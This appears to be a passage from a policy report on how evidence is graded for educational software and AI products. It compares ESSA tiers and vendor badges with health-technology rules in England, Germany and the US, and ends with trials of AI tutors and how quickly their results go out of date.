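The study followed more than 200,000 pupils over three years. Yamkovenko's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* explains that motivated pupils practise more, so the researchers replaced each pupil's own practice time with the average for the rest of the class. They then compared pupils and teachers with themselves in other years, which removes the influence of lasting traits such as a pupil's ability or a teacher's style.

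This doesn't account for other changes that happen at the same time as a change in practice. A teacher might start using the software more in the same year that the school improves its maths teaching. The researchers checked whether more maths practice went with better reading scores, as it might if teaching had improved generally, and found no link. School averages also gave essentially the same result as class averages. But an improvement confined to maths teaching could still have biased the result.

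Average use was about six hours a year. A class that practised for 6.6 hours, or about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 SD compared with no practice. The gains grew roughly in proportion to practice, reaching a projected 0.085 SD at the recommended 30 minutes a week.

The older figure of 0.26 SD is higher partly because the heavy users in the 99-district study did more than the minimum. They averaged about three 20-minute sessions a week for 24 weeks, or 24 hours. At the rate found in the newer study, 24 hours would correspond to about 0.11 SD, still less than half of the older figure. Much of the rest probably came from who those pupils and teachers were. The comparison is loose, though, because the older data are from 2020–21, when the pandemic disrupted schools.

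Emma Brunskill, the Stanford author, sees the result as good news. She says in the university's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* that she had expected pupils to need a minimum amount of practice before they benefited. Pupils below the cut-off benefited too. The gain of 0.031 SD is about half the average in the large commissioned trials, which is respectable for six or seven hours of practice. Higher-achieving pupils gained the most, partly because they spent longer on the software.

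The study isn't independent. Two of its five authors work for Khan Academy, and Brunskill sits on its research advisory board, a connection that Stanford later added to its article. The code is public but the data are not. Yet Khan Academy's staff helped produce an estimate a third the size of the one it had already publicised, which a vendor intent on gaming the ratings would not have done. Yamkovenko, its head of efficacy research, has also explained publicly why simple comparisons of users with non-users mislead.

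### Badges for products without results

Khan Academy has an unusual amount of research to argue about. LearnPlatform, a company that helps districts manage their software, studied the 100 products American schools used most in the first half of the 2022–23 school year, and EdSurge reported the findings.

| Highest ESSA tier supported by published research | Products |
|---|---|
| Strong | 5 |
| Moderate | 0 |
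| Promising | 4 |
| Demonstrates a rationale | 17 |
| None | 74 |

Only nine of the 100 had a published result that qualified for a tier. The most common response to the ESSA tiers was to ignore them, and the next most common was to stop at the lowest tier. LearnPlatform sells studies to vendors, so it had an interest in showing a shortage. It also reviewed companies backed by the Jacobs Foundation, a charity that invests in education technology, and found a similar shortage. Soleanicov and Hills report that 21 percent of the foundation's 53 companies that served schools had run a study that was eligible for a tier. Fewer than half of those studies were rigorous enough to earn one, which leaves about five companies.

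Neither of the clearinghouses described earlier gives products a bottom-tier rating, so vendors get one from private certifiers. Digital Promise's *Research-Based Design* sets out the requirements for its badge. The vendor must submit a logic model with at least five citations to empirical research, and an annotated bibliography that supports five design decisions. It must also have completed one qualitative study of how pupils or teachers experienced the product, and must provide a signed data-privacy letter and a public account of the research behind the product. The badge expires after two years, but vendors can apply again.

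Meeting the requirements on the list takes real work, and a buyer learns that someone thought about the design and that some users had good experiences with the product. But interviews with users can't show whether it improved their reading, so a tutoring product that children enjoy but learn nothing from could meet every requirement.

Instructure's *ESSA Evidence Badges* describes a rival scheme, run under the LearnPlatform name. Its bottom-tier badge requires a research-based case for why the product should help and a "commitment to ongoing research efforts". A vendor could meet the second requirement by promising future research. California, for one, interprets the statute as requiring a study to be under way already, while the Jacobs Foundation accepted a study that was "planned or underway".

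Vendors usually pay for their own evidence, sometimes with help. The Jacobs Foundation offered to match what its companies spent on LearnPlatform's research service, and many quickly accepted. LearnPlatform can base a badge on a study that it designed or carried out itself, so it may both sell the study and certify the result. This doesn't make its badges wrong, but a certifier whose customers are vendors has a reason to keep them happy. Abt Associates also had two roles in i3, advising and judging the evaluators, but the federal government was paying.

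Several certifiers now compete for that business. In an opinion article for The Hechinger Report, Natalia Kucirkova and Michael Levine counted seven certifiers on one industry index and warned that one might call a product usable while another found its teaching unsound. A vendor could advertise whichever verdict it preferred, and that wouldn't break any rules either.

### Whether the promised studies appeared

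Nobody seems to have counted how many products with a bottom-tier badge later had a published study of their effects. A researcher could do this fairly easily by listing every product with that badge in a given year and checking for studies three years later. The Jacobs Foundation planned to repeat its review every year, which would provide some of this information.

At least one company did earn certifications at levels from the bottom tier to the top. Age of Learning, which makes maths and reading games, has also completed two randomised trials. Its chief innovation officer, Sunil Gunderia, told EdSurge that outside evaluation was expensive but "definitely worth it". He thought a company without a logic model shouldn't be in the business, and advised others to start with one, get the bottom tier, and then plan a correlational study.

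There is a good case for the tier as an entry point. A start-up can't pay for a trial with thousands of pupils before it has customers, and requiring one would leave the market to large, established companies. Writing down how a product should work also helps an evaluator decide what to measure. With so few studies available, a stricter rule would leave schools with little to choose from. Polikoff and Scollan-Rowley (2026), in *The Myth of the Evidence-Based Curriculum*, consider it currently impractical to choose teaching materials based on data about what pupils learned.

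Kucirkova and Levine think the bottom tier is too permissive, because vendors must supply some reasoning but nobody checks its quality. They also think randomised trials are too expensive for some products, and sometimes inappropriate. They propose a further tier, modelled on Digital Promise's approach, for products that companies design and study together with teachers. This could improve the products, but it would add another rating that a vendor could earn without showing that pupils learned more.

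A deadline would address the weakness more directly. The i3 development grants also funded unproven ideas, but they required evaluations, which revealed the failures. Similarly, a bottom-tier badge could expire after two or three years unless the vendor published a study of the product's effects, whatever the results. Digital Promise's badge already expires, so the certifier would only have to change the renewal requirements.

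### What vendors tell buyers

The best-known case of overselling predates ESSA. In 2011 The New York Times reported that Carnegie Learning was promising "revolutionary results" from its maths software. A year earlier, the WWC had found that the company's main product, Cognitive Tutor, had "no discernible effects" on high-school pupils' test scores. That finding meant the evidence didn't show a benefit, which is weaker than showing there was none. The slogan omitted the rating, so a buyer who read only the slogan would have expected something very different.

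More recent advertising tends to be accurate but incomplete. NWEA sells a version of Khan Academy's software that the two organisations developed together, and its brochure cites a study of more than 329,000 pupils. According to the brochure, pupils who used the software for the recommended 30 minutes a week exceeded their expected growth by 26 to 38 percent. Both statements match the research, but the growth figure comes from only the 18,009 pupils who reached that level of use, and a reader could easily assume it applies to all 329,000. The percentages also help sell the product, since officials in Spohn and colleagues' experiment were more willing to recommend a programme when they saw its effect as a percentage change.

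Journalists can repeat the same impression. THE Journal's *NWEA Study* (2022) reported the earlier research under a headline about big gains for pupils who practised 30 minutes a week, then said that the study had tracked 180,000 pupils. Only about 8,500 of them had practised that much.

Vendors can also award themselves a tier, since the law doesn't require a clearinghouse to confirm it. Grimaldi's *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains* sorts Khan Academy's research into the top three ESSA tiers. Some of its ratings are cautious. It rates the study with the 30-minute cut-off as "promising", although the WWC might have accepted a similar study as "moderate".

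The first item under "strong" is more doubtful. It is a randomised trial in India with gains of 0.44 to 0.47 SD, which is enormous for education research. But all the schools in the trial had Khan Academy, as Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krisakowski and Agarwal explain in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*. The treatment was a person in charge of the computer lab who made sure that pupils used the software for about an hour a week. Grimaldi's description does mention that the comparison schools had the software. The trial is good evidence for hiring such a person, but it can't show how much pupils gain from having Khan Academy, which is what a district deciding whether to buy it wants to know.

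Even when a trial is independent, a vendor can choose which result to emphasise. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, discusses a 2026 trial of its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which Khan Academy did not help design or run. He chose to "anchor on" an effect of 0.14 SD, which comes from a secondary analysis of pupils who were below grade level, adjusted to estimate the effect of a full year of active participation. He says so openly, and estimating the effect on participants is legitimate. But a district that buys the tutor will get the average effect on all pupils, including those who hardly open it.

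Parents in Los Angeles and Washington, DC, have fought their districts' contracts for i-Ready, according to Chalkbeat's *Millions of students use i-Ready* (2026). Curriculum Associates says that about a third of American pupils use the product and that a solid library of research supports it. A parents' group, Schools Beyond Screens DC, objects in *Why DC Should Not Renew i-Ready* that the company paid for most of the studies on its website, and that Evidence for ESSA had reviewed only one study, which covered fifth-graders during the pandemic. The group is campaigning against the product, so its summary may not be balanced. But its point about grades is fair, because a study of fifth-graders gives little support to a contract that starts in kindergarten.

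No regulator seems to have punished a vendor for misstating an ESSA tier, and the legal definition of the tiers includes no penalty. Kucirkova and Levine want states and districts to penalise false claims. Their main example is AllHere, whose chatbot for Los Angeles schools launched to great publicity in March 2024, three months before the company collapsed. A fine might have deterred some of AllHere's promises, but it wouldn't have deterred most of the claims described here, because they were true but incomplete.

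Districts could do more through their contracts. Los Angeles has asked all its vendors for evidence, and Chicago has added evidence requirements to its purchasing process. Holt suggests that districts could pay only for the time pupils spend on a product. At $30 per pupil, a district with 1,000 pupils pays $30,000 for the reading tutor. If only 50 of them (5 percent) use it as recommended, the district pays $600 for each regular user. If it paid $30 only for regular users, the bill would be $1,500, and the vendor would have a strong reason to find out why the other 950 weren't using the product as recommended. One education leader proposed to Holt that districts pay for higher test scores instead, but such a contract would need a comparison group to show how much of the improvement the product had caused.

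## How health care grades evidence for digital and AI products

Since 2020, Germany has had a rule that a health app loses its bottom-tier status if the promised study never appears. No US law does this for school products. England and the United States also ask for evidence before hospitals buy digital health products or companies sell them, but England's rules are voluntary and the US rules often don't require a study of patients.

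### England: more risk, more evidence

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on what is worth paying for. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* sorts products by what they do. Tier A products save money or staff time without directly affecting anyone's health, such as a program that plans nurses' shifts. Tier B products help people look after their own health or keep in touch with the people treating them. Tier C products, such as software that flags patients at risk of infection, diagnose or treat illness or guide the clinicians who do.

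NICE uses these risk tiers to decide how much evidence to ask for. Every product has to meet basic standards, such as describing who it is for and what it is expected to change. Tier C products also need studies showing that they are effective, and the kind of study depends on the claim. An app that treats depression needs a comparison of patients' outcomes, while software that reads scans needs at least a test of its accuracy.

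The first version of NICE's framework, published in December 2018, did not cover AI that keeps learning after its release, which NICE calls "adaptive algorithms". HTN's *NICE updates evidence standards framework to include AI and data-driven tech* (2022) reports that an update in August 2022 added them. The company and the buyer are supposed to agree in advance how they will track the product's use and performance. The update also identified a smaller set of standards, NICE's nearest equivalent to a bottom tier, for products that the health service wants to try while it collects evidence.

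YHEC's *Evidence Standard Framework (ESF)* (2025), a guide from a health economics consultancy, confirms that health service buyers can use the framework but don't have to. This is the framework's weakness, although some public bodies have adopted it anyway. According to NICE, Health Technology Wales uses it to judge whether a product is mature enough for a full appraisal. But the framework doesn't come with a list of rated products, so a hospital that uses it has to collect and judge the vendor's studies itself, which many buyers can't do.

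Evidence may soon matter more. In 2025 NICE merged its programmes for assessing health technology and, as Digital Health reports, consulted until October on how to extend its "technology appraisals" to devices, diagnostics and digital tools. A favourable appraisal of a medicine obliges the health service to pay for it, and vendors would have a much stronger reason to run trials if the same rule applied to their products. In May 2026 NICE and the health department also announced plans for a similar voluntary framework for adult social care, according to VODG's *Developing Evidence for Digital Technologies in Adult Social Care* (2026).

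### Germany: a bottom tier with a deadline

German doctors can prescribe apps called *digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (DiGA), and the statutory health insurers have to pay for any app on an official list. About half of those listed are for mental illness, and others treat back pain, tinnitus or obesity. Most are courses or exercise programmes that do not depend on AI, but the way they get onto the list is relevant here.

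Germany's federal medicines and devices institute, BfArM, has three months to check an app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence of benefit. An app with convincing evidence gets a permanent listing. If the evidence is incomplete, the maker of a lower-risk app can submit an evaluation plan and get a provisional listing for up to 12 months, as BIOPRO's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung (DiGAV)* (2026) explains. BfArM can extend this to 24 months. When the provisional period ends, it is supposed to remove any app whose maker has not shown a benefit. Higher-risk apps (class IIb under medical device law) can't use the provisional route.

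This is stricter from the start than ESSA's bottom tier, because the maker needs preliminary data as well as an argument. Germany's health ministry reports that more than 200 makers have applied since May 2020. BfArM had listed only 68 apps by the end of 2024. Some applicants were presumably still waiting, but many must have given up or been turned down.

The annual report of the insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), accounts for every app listed up to the end of 2025.

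| Status on 31 December 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Permanent after a provisional listing | 34 |
| Still provisional | 10 |
| Removed | 16 |
| All apps ever listed | 74 |

BfArM removed a seventeenth app from its list in January 2026. By October, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), the list had 62 apps, 50 of them permanent, which leaves about 12 provisional.

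Of the 50 provisional listings settled by the end of 2025, BfArM accepted the benefit of 34 (68 percent), although it narrowed the permitted uses of about a fifth of those apps. The other 16 left the list. These figures exist only because of the deadline, and there are no comparable ones for American bottom-tier badges.

### How good the trials are

A success rate of 68 percent is suspiciously high. About 22 percent of the i3 development grants with sound evaluations succeeded. BfArM's first check probably explains part of the difference because it screens out the weakest ideas, and the trials may explain much of the rest.

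SVDGV's *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), from the app makers' trade association, cites an analysis in which the makers of permanently listed German health apps had all submitted randomised trials. Only five of the 100 most-used American school products had evidence that good. But Kolominsky-Rabas and colleagues (2022) found a high risk of bias in the trials behind the first permanently listed apps, due to patient dropout and a lack of blinding.

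Blinding, which means keeping patients from knowing which treatment they are getting, is hard to do with an app. It matters a great deal when the outcome is a questionnaire about mood. Suppose half the people in a depression trial get an app while the others carry on as before. Those with the app may report feeling better partly because they expect to, and those without it may report feeling worse because they are disappointed. The app's apparent benefit includes both effects, and randomisation doesn't remove either. A reading test is less exposed to this problem because it measures performance rather than self-reported feelings. The makers also organise and pay for these trials, so something like the developer effect is likely too.

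Removal from the list doesn't prove that an app is useless. The maker may have run out of money or recruited too few patients. BVMed, a medical technology trade association, suggests that unclear or very high requirements also cause some of the difficulties.

### Who pays while the evidence is missing

The maker sets its own price for the first 12 months. By the end of 2025, makers had charged between €119 and €2,077 for a first prescription, usually for 90 days of use. After that first year, the maker charges a price negotiated with the insurers. The 40 apps that had a negotiated price cost €227 on average, down from €552.

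Suppose an app is prescribed 1,000 times in its first year at €552 each. The maker receives €552,000, which is €325,000 more than at the negotiated price, and keeps it even if BfArM later removes the app. The deadline gives the maker a reason to run a trial, but the result affects only payments from the thirteenth month onwards. For that period, the maker repays the difference between the two prices if the app succeeds and normally repays everything if it fails.

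Repayment also depends on the maker still having the money. Provisional listings have lasted 20 months on average, and the insurers can't negotiate a price until a listing ends, so the debts can become large. Nine makers had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025.

The worst case is sinCephalea, a migraine prevention app that cost €690. BfArM listed it provisionally in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later because it was not convinced of any benefit. The maker sued, and a court ordered BfArM to relist the app while the case continued. The maker then became insolvent in February 2025, and the app left the list in January 2026 after another court decision. Insurers had paid the full price for over three years, and GKV-Spitzenverband estimates that more than €10 million in repayments may never reach them.

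Failed apps have cost the insurers relatively little. They spent about €7.5 million on the 16 removed apps during the apps' first years, which they can't recover, and could lose another €25 million or so in unpaid debts. Together that is about 8 percent of the €400 million they have spent on all apps. High first-year prices have cost them more. GKV-Spitzenverband calculates that they have paid €56 million more for apps in their first years than they would have at the average negotiated price, mostly for apps that stayed on the list.

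The insurers want to abolish provisional listing. AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), a press release from the association of one large group of insurers, also calls for this, and for a trial period of at least 14 days for patients. Both organisations would save money from these changes, and their complaint about prices is justified. But 34 of the 48 permanent apps were first listed provisionally, and some of their makers might never have paid for a trial without the income. Paying provisional apps about €227, with a bonus for those that succeed, would remove most of the cost and keep the deadline.

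Provisional status also does little to restrain advertising. GKV-Spitzenverband has seen makers promise "clinically confirmed" effectiveness for apps that BfArM was still assessing. It blames marketing for the rise of the obesity app Oviva Direkt, which accounted for 44 percent of all apps patients activated in 2025. Demand for weight-loss help probably contributed too.

The rules are now moving from a single test towards continuous measurement. Since July 2026, makers of permanently listed apps have been recording how long and how often patients use them, and they must first report in April 2027. They will also have to report patients' satisfaction and health. GKV-Spitzenverband and the makers, who usually disagree, both call this bureaucracy and say nobody will learn anything from it. They are right that the data can't show whether an app works, because there is no comparison group, but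 it will show how many patients stop using an app in the first week, which is useful to buyers.

Payment linked to results and discounts for high sales both begin in 2027, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026). SVDGV objects that the discounts make sales count for more than proven benefit. In October 2026 lawmakers were considering a further deduction equal to the share of users who give up within 28 days. If a fifth of users gave up, a price of €227 would fall to about €182. SVDGV argues that some patients stop because they are better or have gone into hospital. The proposed deduction is similar to Holt's suggestion that school districts pay only for software that pupils use.

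### The United States: cleared because it resembles something else

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, including software that counts as a device. It had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by July 2025, according to TechTarget. Nearly all were authorised through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness.

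A claim that a product is similar to one the FDA has already cleared is a different kind of claim from those on an evidence ladder. Suppose a company wants to sell software that spots bleeding in brain scans. It finds a similar cleared product and runs its own software on a few hundred stored scans to show that it is about as accurate. Neither company has to find out whether patients do better in hospitals that use its product. A third company can then cite the second product, a fourth can cite the third, and the chain may never include a trial with patients.

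*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 AI devices. Of these summaries, 505 (56 percent) reported a clinical performance study, and 218 (24 percent) stated that none had been done. Only 41 reported a prospective study, which follows patients forward in time, and 12 (about one in 75) reported a randomised one.

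This may be reasonable for low-risk software. A trial of every program that measures heart chamber volume would cost a lot and add little information if the program's measurements agree with a cardiologist's. The same approach is harder to defend when the software changes who gets treated.

### Recalls of untested devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database to check whether those without reported clinical testing had more problems later. A recall can mean a software fix or a warning to users, and the device often stays on sale. Sixty devices (6.3 percent) were involved in 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices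 in general.

Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. If 4 percent of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10 percent of those without it would be.

The link may not be causal. Some AI devices are large machines, such as scanners, with AI among their features. A maker can usually get a new scanner cleared without a clinical study, and scanners have many parts that can fail. Twenty-seven of the recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards, which an algorithm alone is unlikely to have caused. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but had 92 percent of the recalls, perhaps because they sell more equipment or have more staff watching for faults. The adjustment didn't account for the number of units sold or whether a device was only software.

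The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial. The odds ratio is better evidence than that proportion, because the vast majority of AI devices that weren't recalled hadn't been through a trial either.

Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) later found a similar pattern among 903 devices, where those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Devices that people had used incorrectly appeared to have about three times the risk of recall, but the plausible range ran from just under one to almost 11 times, so this is weak evidence. The two studies used much the same devices and recall records, so they don't independently confirm the pattern.

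Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA either require tests on patients before clearance or issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option is essentially the German rule. It would suit devices whose benefit is plausible but whose performance in ordinary hospitals is unknown. However, the sinCephalea case suggests that Congress would have to make the expiry date strict.

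Recalls can also miss errors, because someone first has to notice that the device is wrong. If an alarm doesn't go off for a patient who later falls ill, the case looks much like any other in which the disease was hard to spot.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of a large share of American patients, built a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals began using it. Epic sold it without FDA clearance, so there was no public summary of its evidence.

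Epic told its customers that its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

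| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and seven out of eight patients it flagged didn't have it. The real benefit of such a system is finding patients with sepsis whose doctors have not given them antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 of these patients, but staff would have had to respond to almost 7,000 alerts to find them.

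Epic objected that hospitals are meant to tune the model to their own patients and that the study tested it untuned. Tuning the alert threshold trades missed cases for false alarms, but it can't raise the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), suggests that the same model can look good or bad depending on when it is measured. Across about 77,000 hospital stays, the model's AUC was 0.87 when the study counted scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 using only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A vendor could therefore truthfully report an AUC of 0.87 for a model whose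 alerts give a hospital almost no new information.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022, after STAT, a health news site, had reported on its faults. No regulator or clearinghouse had required the change. Epic changed the model's definition of sepsis, made it rely less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 study needed only records the hospital already had, so any large hospital with a statistician could have run the same check before turning on the alerts.

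The model may still help patients despite its poor accuracy. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital to two groups, and staff, including a pharmacist, saw the model's warnings for only one group. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others. The trial was small and limited to one department, and having a pharmacist follow up on each alert may have mattered more than the algorithm. But it measured what happened to patients, which an AUC does not.

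### Mammograms in Sweden

MASAI, the best-known trial of a medical AI system, was designed from the start to answer that kind of question. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In 2021 and 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading supported by AI software called Transpara. In the AI group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

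Lång and colleagues (2023) reported on the first 80,000 women in the trial, mainly to check that it was safe to continue. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on all the participants. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, in the group screened without AI. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group.

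Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused any trouble. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and treating such a cancer sometimes harms a woman who would have been fine without treatment. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Many of these were missed at screening, and they tend to be more dangerous.

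Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported that result in *The Lancet* in January. There were 82 interval cancers in the group screened with AI, or 1.55 per 1,000 women, and 93 in the group screened without it, or 1.76 per 1,000. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so chance could explain the difference. The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20 percent higher with AI, not to show an improvement, and the result narrowly met that standard. Screening also caught 81 percent of cancers with AI and 74 percent without it, a statistically significant difference.

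Evidence tiers like ESSA's would suit this trial poorly because the top tier requires a significant benefit. MASAI's main finding was that AI did no meaningful harm while saving nearly half of the reading work. The trial would qualify for the top tier only because screening with AI also found more cancers. But a hospital short of radiologists might have bought the system for the saved time alone, and a trial that rules out meaningful harm is the right evidence for that decision.

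The FDA cleared Transpara in 2018, years before any of these results, so a buyer could not have known from the clearance that Transpara would do well in a trial when most other products had never had one. The trial was limited to one region of Sweden, experienced radiologists, and one version of one product. It has not measured deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years. A hospital in another country could reasonably use the trial as a reason to try Transpara, but it would still need to count its own missed cancers. A rival product would need its own trial, even if it resembled Transpara.

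## What evidence exists for AI products in schools and how long it stays valid

In a 2025 survey by RAND, a research organisation, 54 percent of American middle and high school students and 53 percent of English, maths and science teachers reported using AI for school, according to *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review of research published up to September 2025, found no sound study of how AI use affected these students' learning.

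### What the Stanford reviewers found

Researchers had collected 818 papers on AI in school education, up from 28 in January 2023. Nearly half described how people use AI, and nearly half were technical work such as building and testing models. An AI model screened the papers against What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) standards, and the researchers checked the ones it picked. That left 20 studies that could show cause and effect, about one in 40.

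Fourteen of the 20 studies were about students' use of AI. Seven took place in universities and seven in high schools outside the US. Some lasted a single session of 20 minutes. Students generally did better while they had the AI, but the results were mixed once they had to work without it.

In a November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed 868 newer papers. Of the 201 randomised trials and quasi-experiments among them, 32 were good enough to include, which brought the total to 52 studies. None of the 52 shows whether any gains last. A few studies retested students three days to a week later, and one tested Brazilian undergraduates after 45 days and found that those who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less.

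Five of the new studies cover American school pupils using AI, but some are of limited use to a buyer. One had only 58 participants. Another examined how ChatGPT's release affected work on an existing maths platform. After the release, older students spent less time on problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot, and their odds of answering such problems correctly under supervision fell by about 25 percent compared with problems that were hard to paste.

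Two more are quasi-experiments on Coursemojo, a product that asks sixth-graders about what they read and comments on their writing. Its users scored higher on state English tests in both studies, but in one they did no better on NWEA's MAP, a commercial test. The fifth is a large randomised trial with a disappointing main result.

### Five large trials

Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran that trial with 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools. All the pupils practised maths on the same software, but only some had its AI tutor, which gave hints and explanations. The tutor slowed pupils down, so they finished fewer questions, and it didn't improve their overall scores on a later test. The researchers also required some pupils, chosen at random, to get three questions right in a row before moving on. Among those pupils, the tutor improved answers to one practised question but not the broader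 score. Because all the pupils used the software, the trial isolates what the AI added, which a district needs to know if it is paying extra for an AI feature.

In a trial in Türkiye, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,000 high school pupils practise maths over four 90-minute sessions with a textbook, an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or a version of GPT-4 that gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers. Both chatbots raised marks substantially during practice. On a closed-book exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as the textbook group. A vendor that measured only the practice sessions could have truthfully advertised a large gain for either chatbot.

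The best result for pupils comes from Sierra Leone, where 1,423 seventh- and eighth-graders took part in an eight-week trial. Teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons. Pupils worked in pairs towards goals the teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. They gained 0.258 SD more than pupils in ordinary lessons, about four times the average in the large commissioned trials described earlier. Google's own team helped run the study, so the usual discount for developers' research would reduce the figure to about 0.15 SD. Some of the gain may also have come from the pair work and discussion. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most.

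AI can also advise the teacher. Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to human tutors while they teach online. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it for two months with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils from American schools with many poor children. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors.

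In a semester-long trial with 193 teachers in Türkiye, Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave some of the teachers a general teaching chatbot, which they used mostly to produce materials that they barely edited. Their pupils became less motivated and less confident. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. The result suggesting that AI helps weaker teachers most came from a product that does a different job, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Together they show that even a good trial of one AI product is weak evidence about another.

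### How quickly a result goes out of date

The evidence may not apply well to next year's version of the same product either. Fesler and colleagues warn that findings may be closely tied to the version researchers tested. One of their 20 studies, on 344 pupils in England, used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in November 2022. The peer-reviewed paper is dated 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

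Suppose the vendor of the AI reading tutor runs a trial that lasts a nine-month school year. Analysing the data and writing the paper takes six months, and a quick review takes another five, about as long as Stanford's reviewers needed after their cut-off date. Buyers see the result 20 months after the trial began. If the vendor changes the underlying model every six months, which is slow by current standards, the model will have changed three times by then. With a comprehensive WWC review, which can take up to three years, it would change several more times before buyers saw the result.

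EdReports, a non-profit that reviews teaching materials, examined ten curriculum and software companies and found that only one had outside evidence that its AI features improved learning. Schools often don't know that products they already use have changed. *Study* (2026), Apfel's EdSurge report on the findings, quotes a Pennsylvania principal who discovered that the school's existing software had AI in it. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs Digital Promise, fears that "quality assurance at adoption no longer guarantees quality at instruction".

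An old trial will sometimes understate what a product can do with a newer model, so a product that failed with a 2023 model deserves another trial. But a model that is better at solving maths problems is also better at doing a pupil's homework. In Bastani's trial, the ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice marks but lowered their exam results.

### Which changes should void a rating

No AI product would keep its rating for long if every update voided it, but ignoring updates would let a vendor keep a "strong" label on a version that nobody has tested. The trials give some guidance on which updates should void a rating, because several of them kept the model the same and changed something else.

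Both of Bastani's chatbots ran on GPT-4, but only one harmed exam scores. In a five-month trial, 770 high school students in Taiwan used the same GPT-4o tutor. Students scored 0.15 SD higher if the software chose their next problem based on how they were working than if it followed a fixed order. But adding prompts about motivation or study strategy to a chatbot made no significant difference to what 241 German pupils learned. The results seem to depend on how much of the work the software leaves to the pupil and what it gives them to do next, and a vendor can change either without changing the model.

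| Change to the reading tutor | What should happen to its rating |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes, new colours, faster servers | Keep it |
| New model, but replies to a fixed set of pupil questions are much the same | Keep it provisionally and check scores at the next local pilot |
| New model or prompt that gives away more answers | Void it |
| Pupils can now skip ahead without mastering a skill | Void it |
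| AI messages now reach pupils without a human tutor checking them | Void it |
| New subject or age group | Keep it only for the original group |

The fifth row matters because of a small British trial in which human tutors approved every message from Google's LearnLM before pupils saw it. Those pupils did at least as well as pupils taught by human tutors alone. This result is not evidence for a product that omits the human check to save money.

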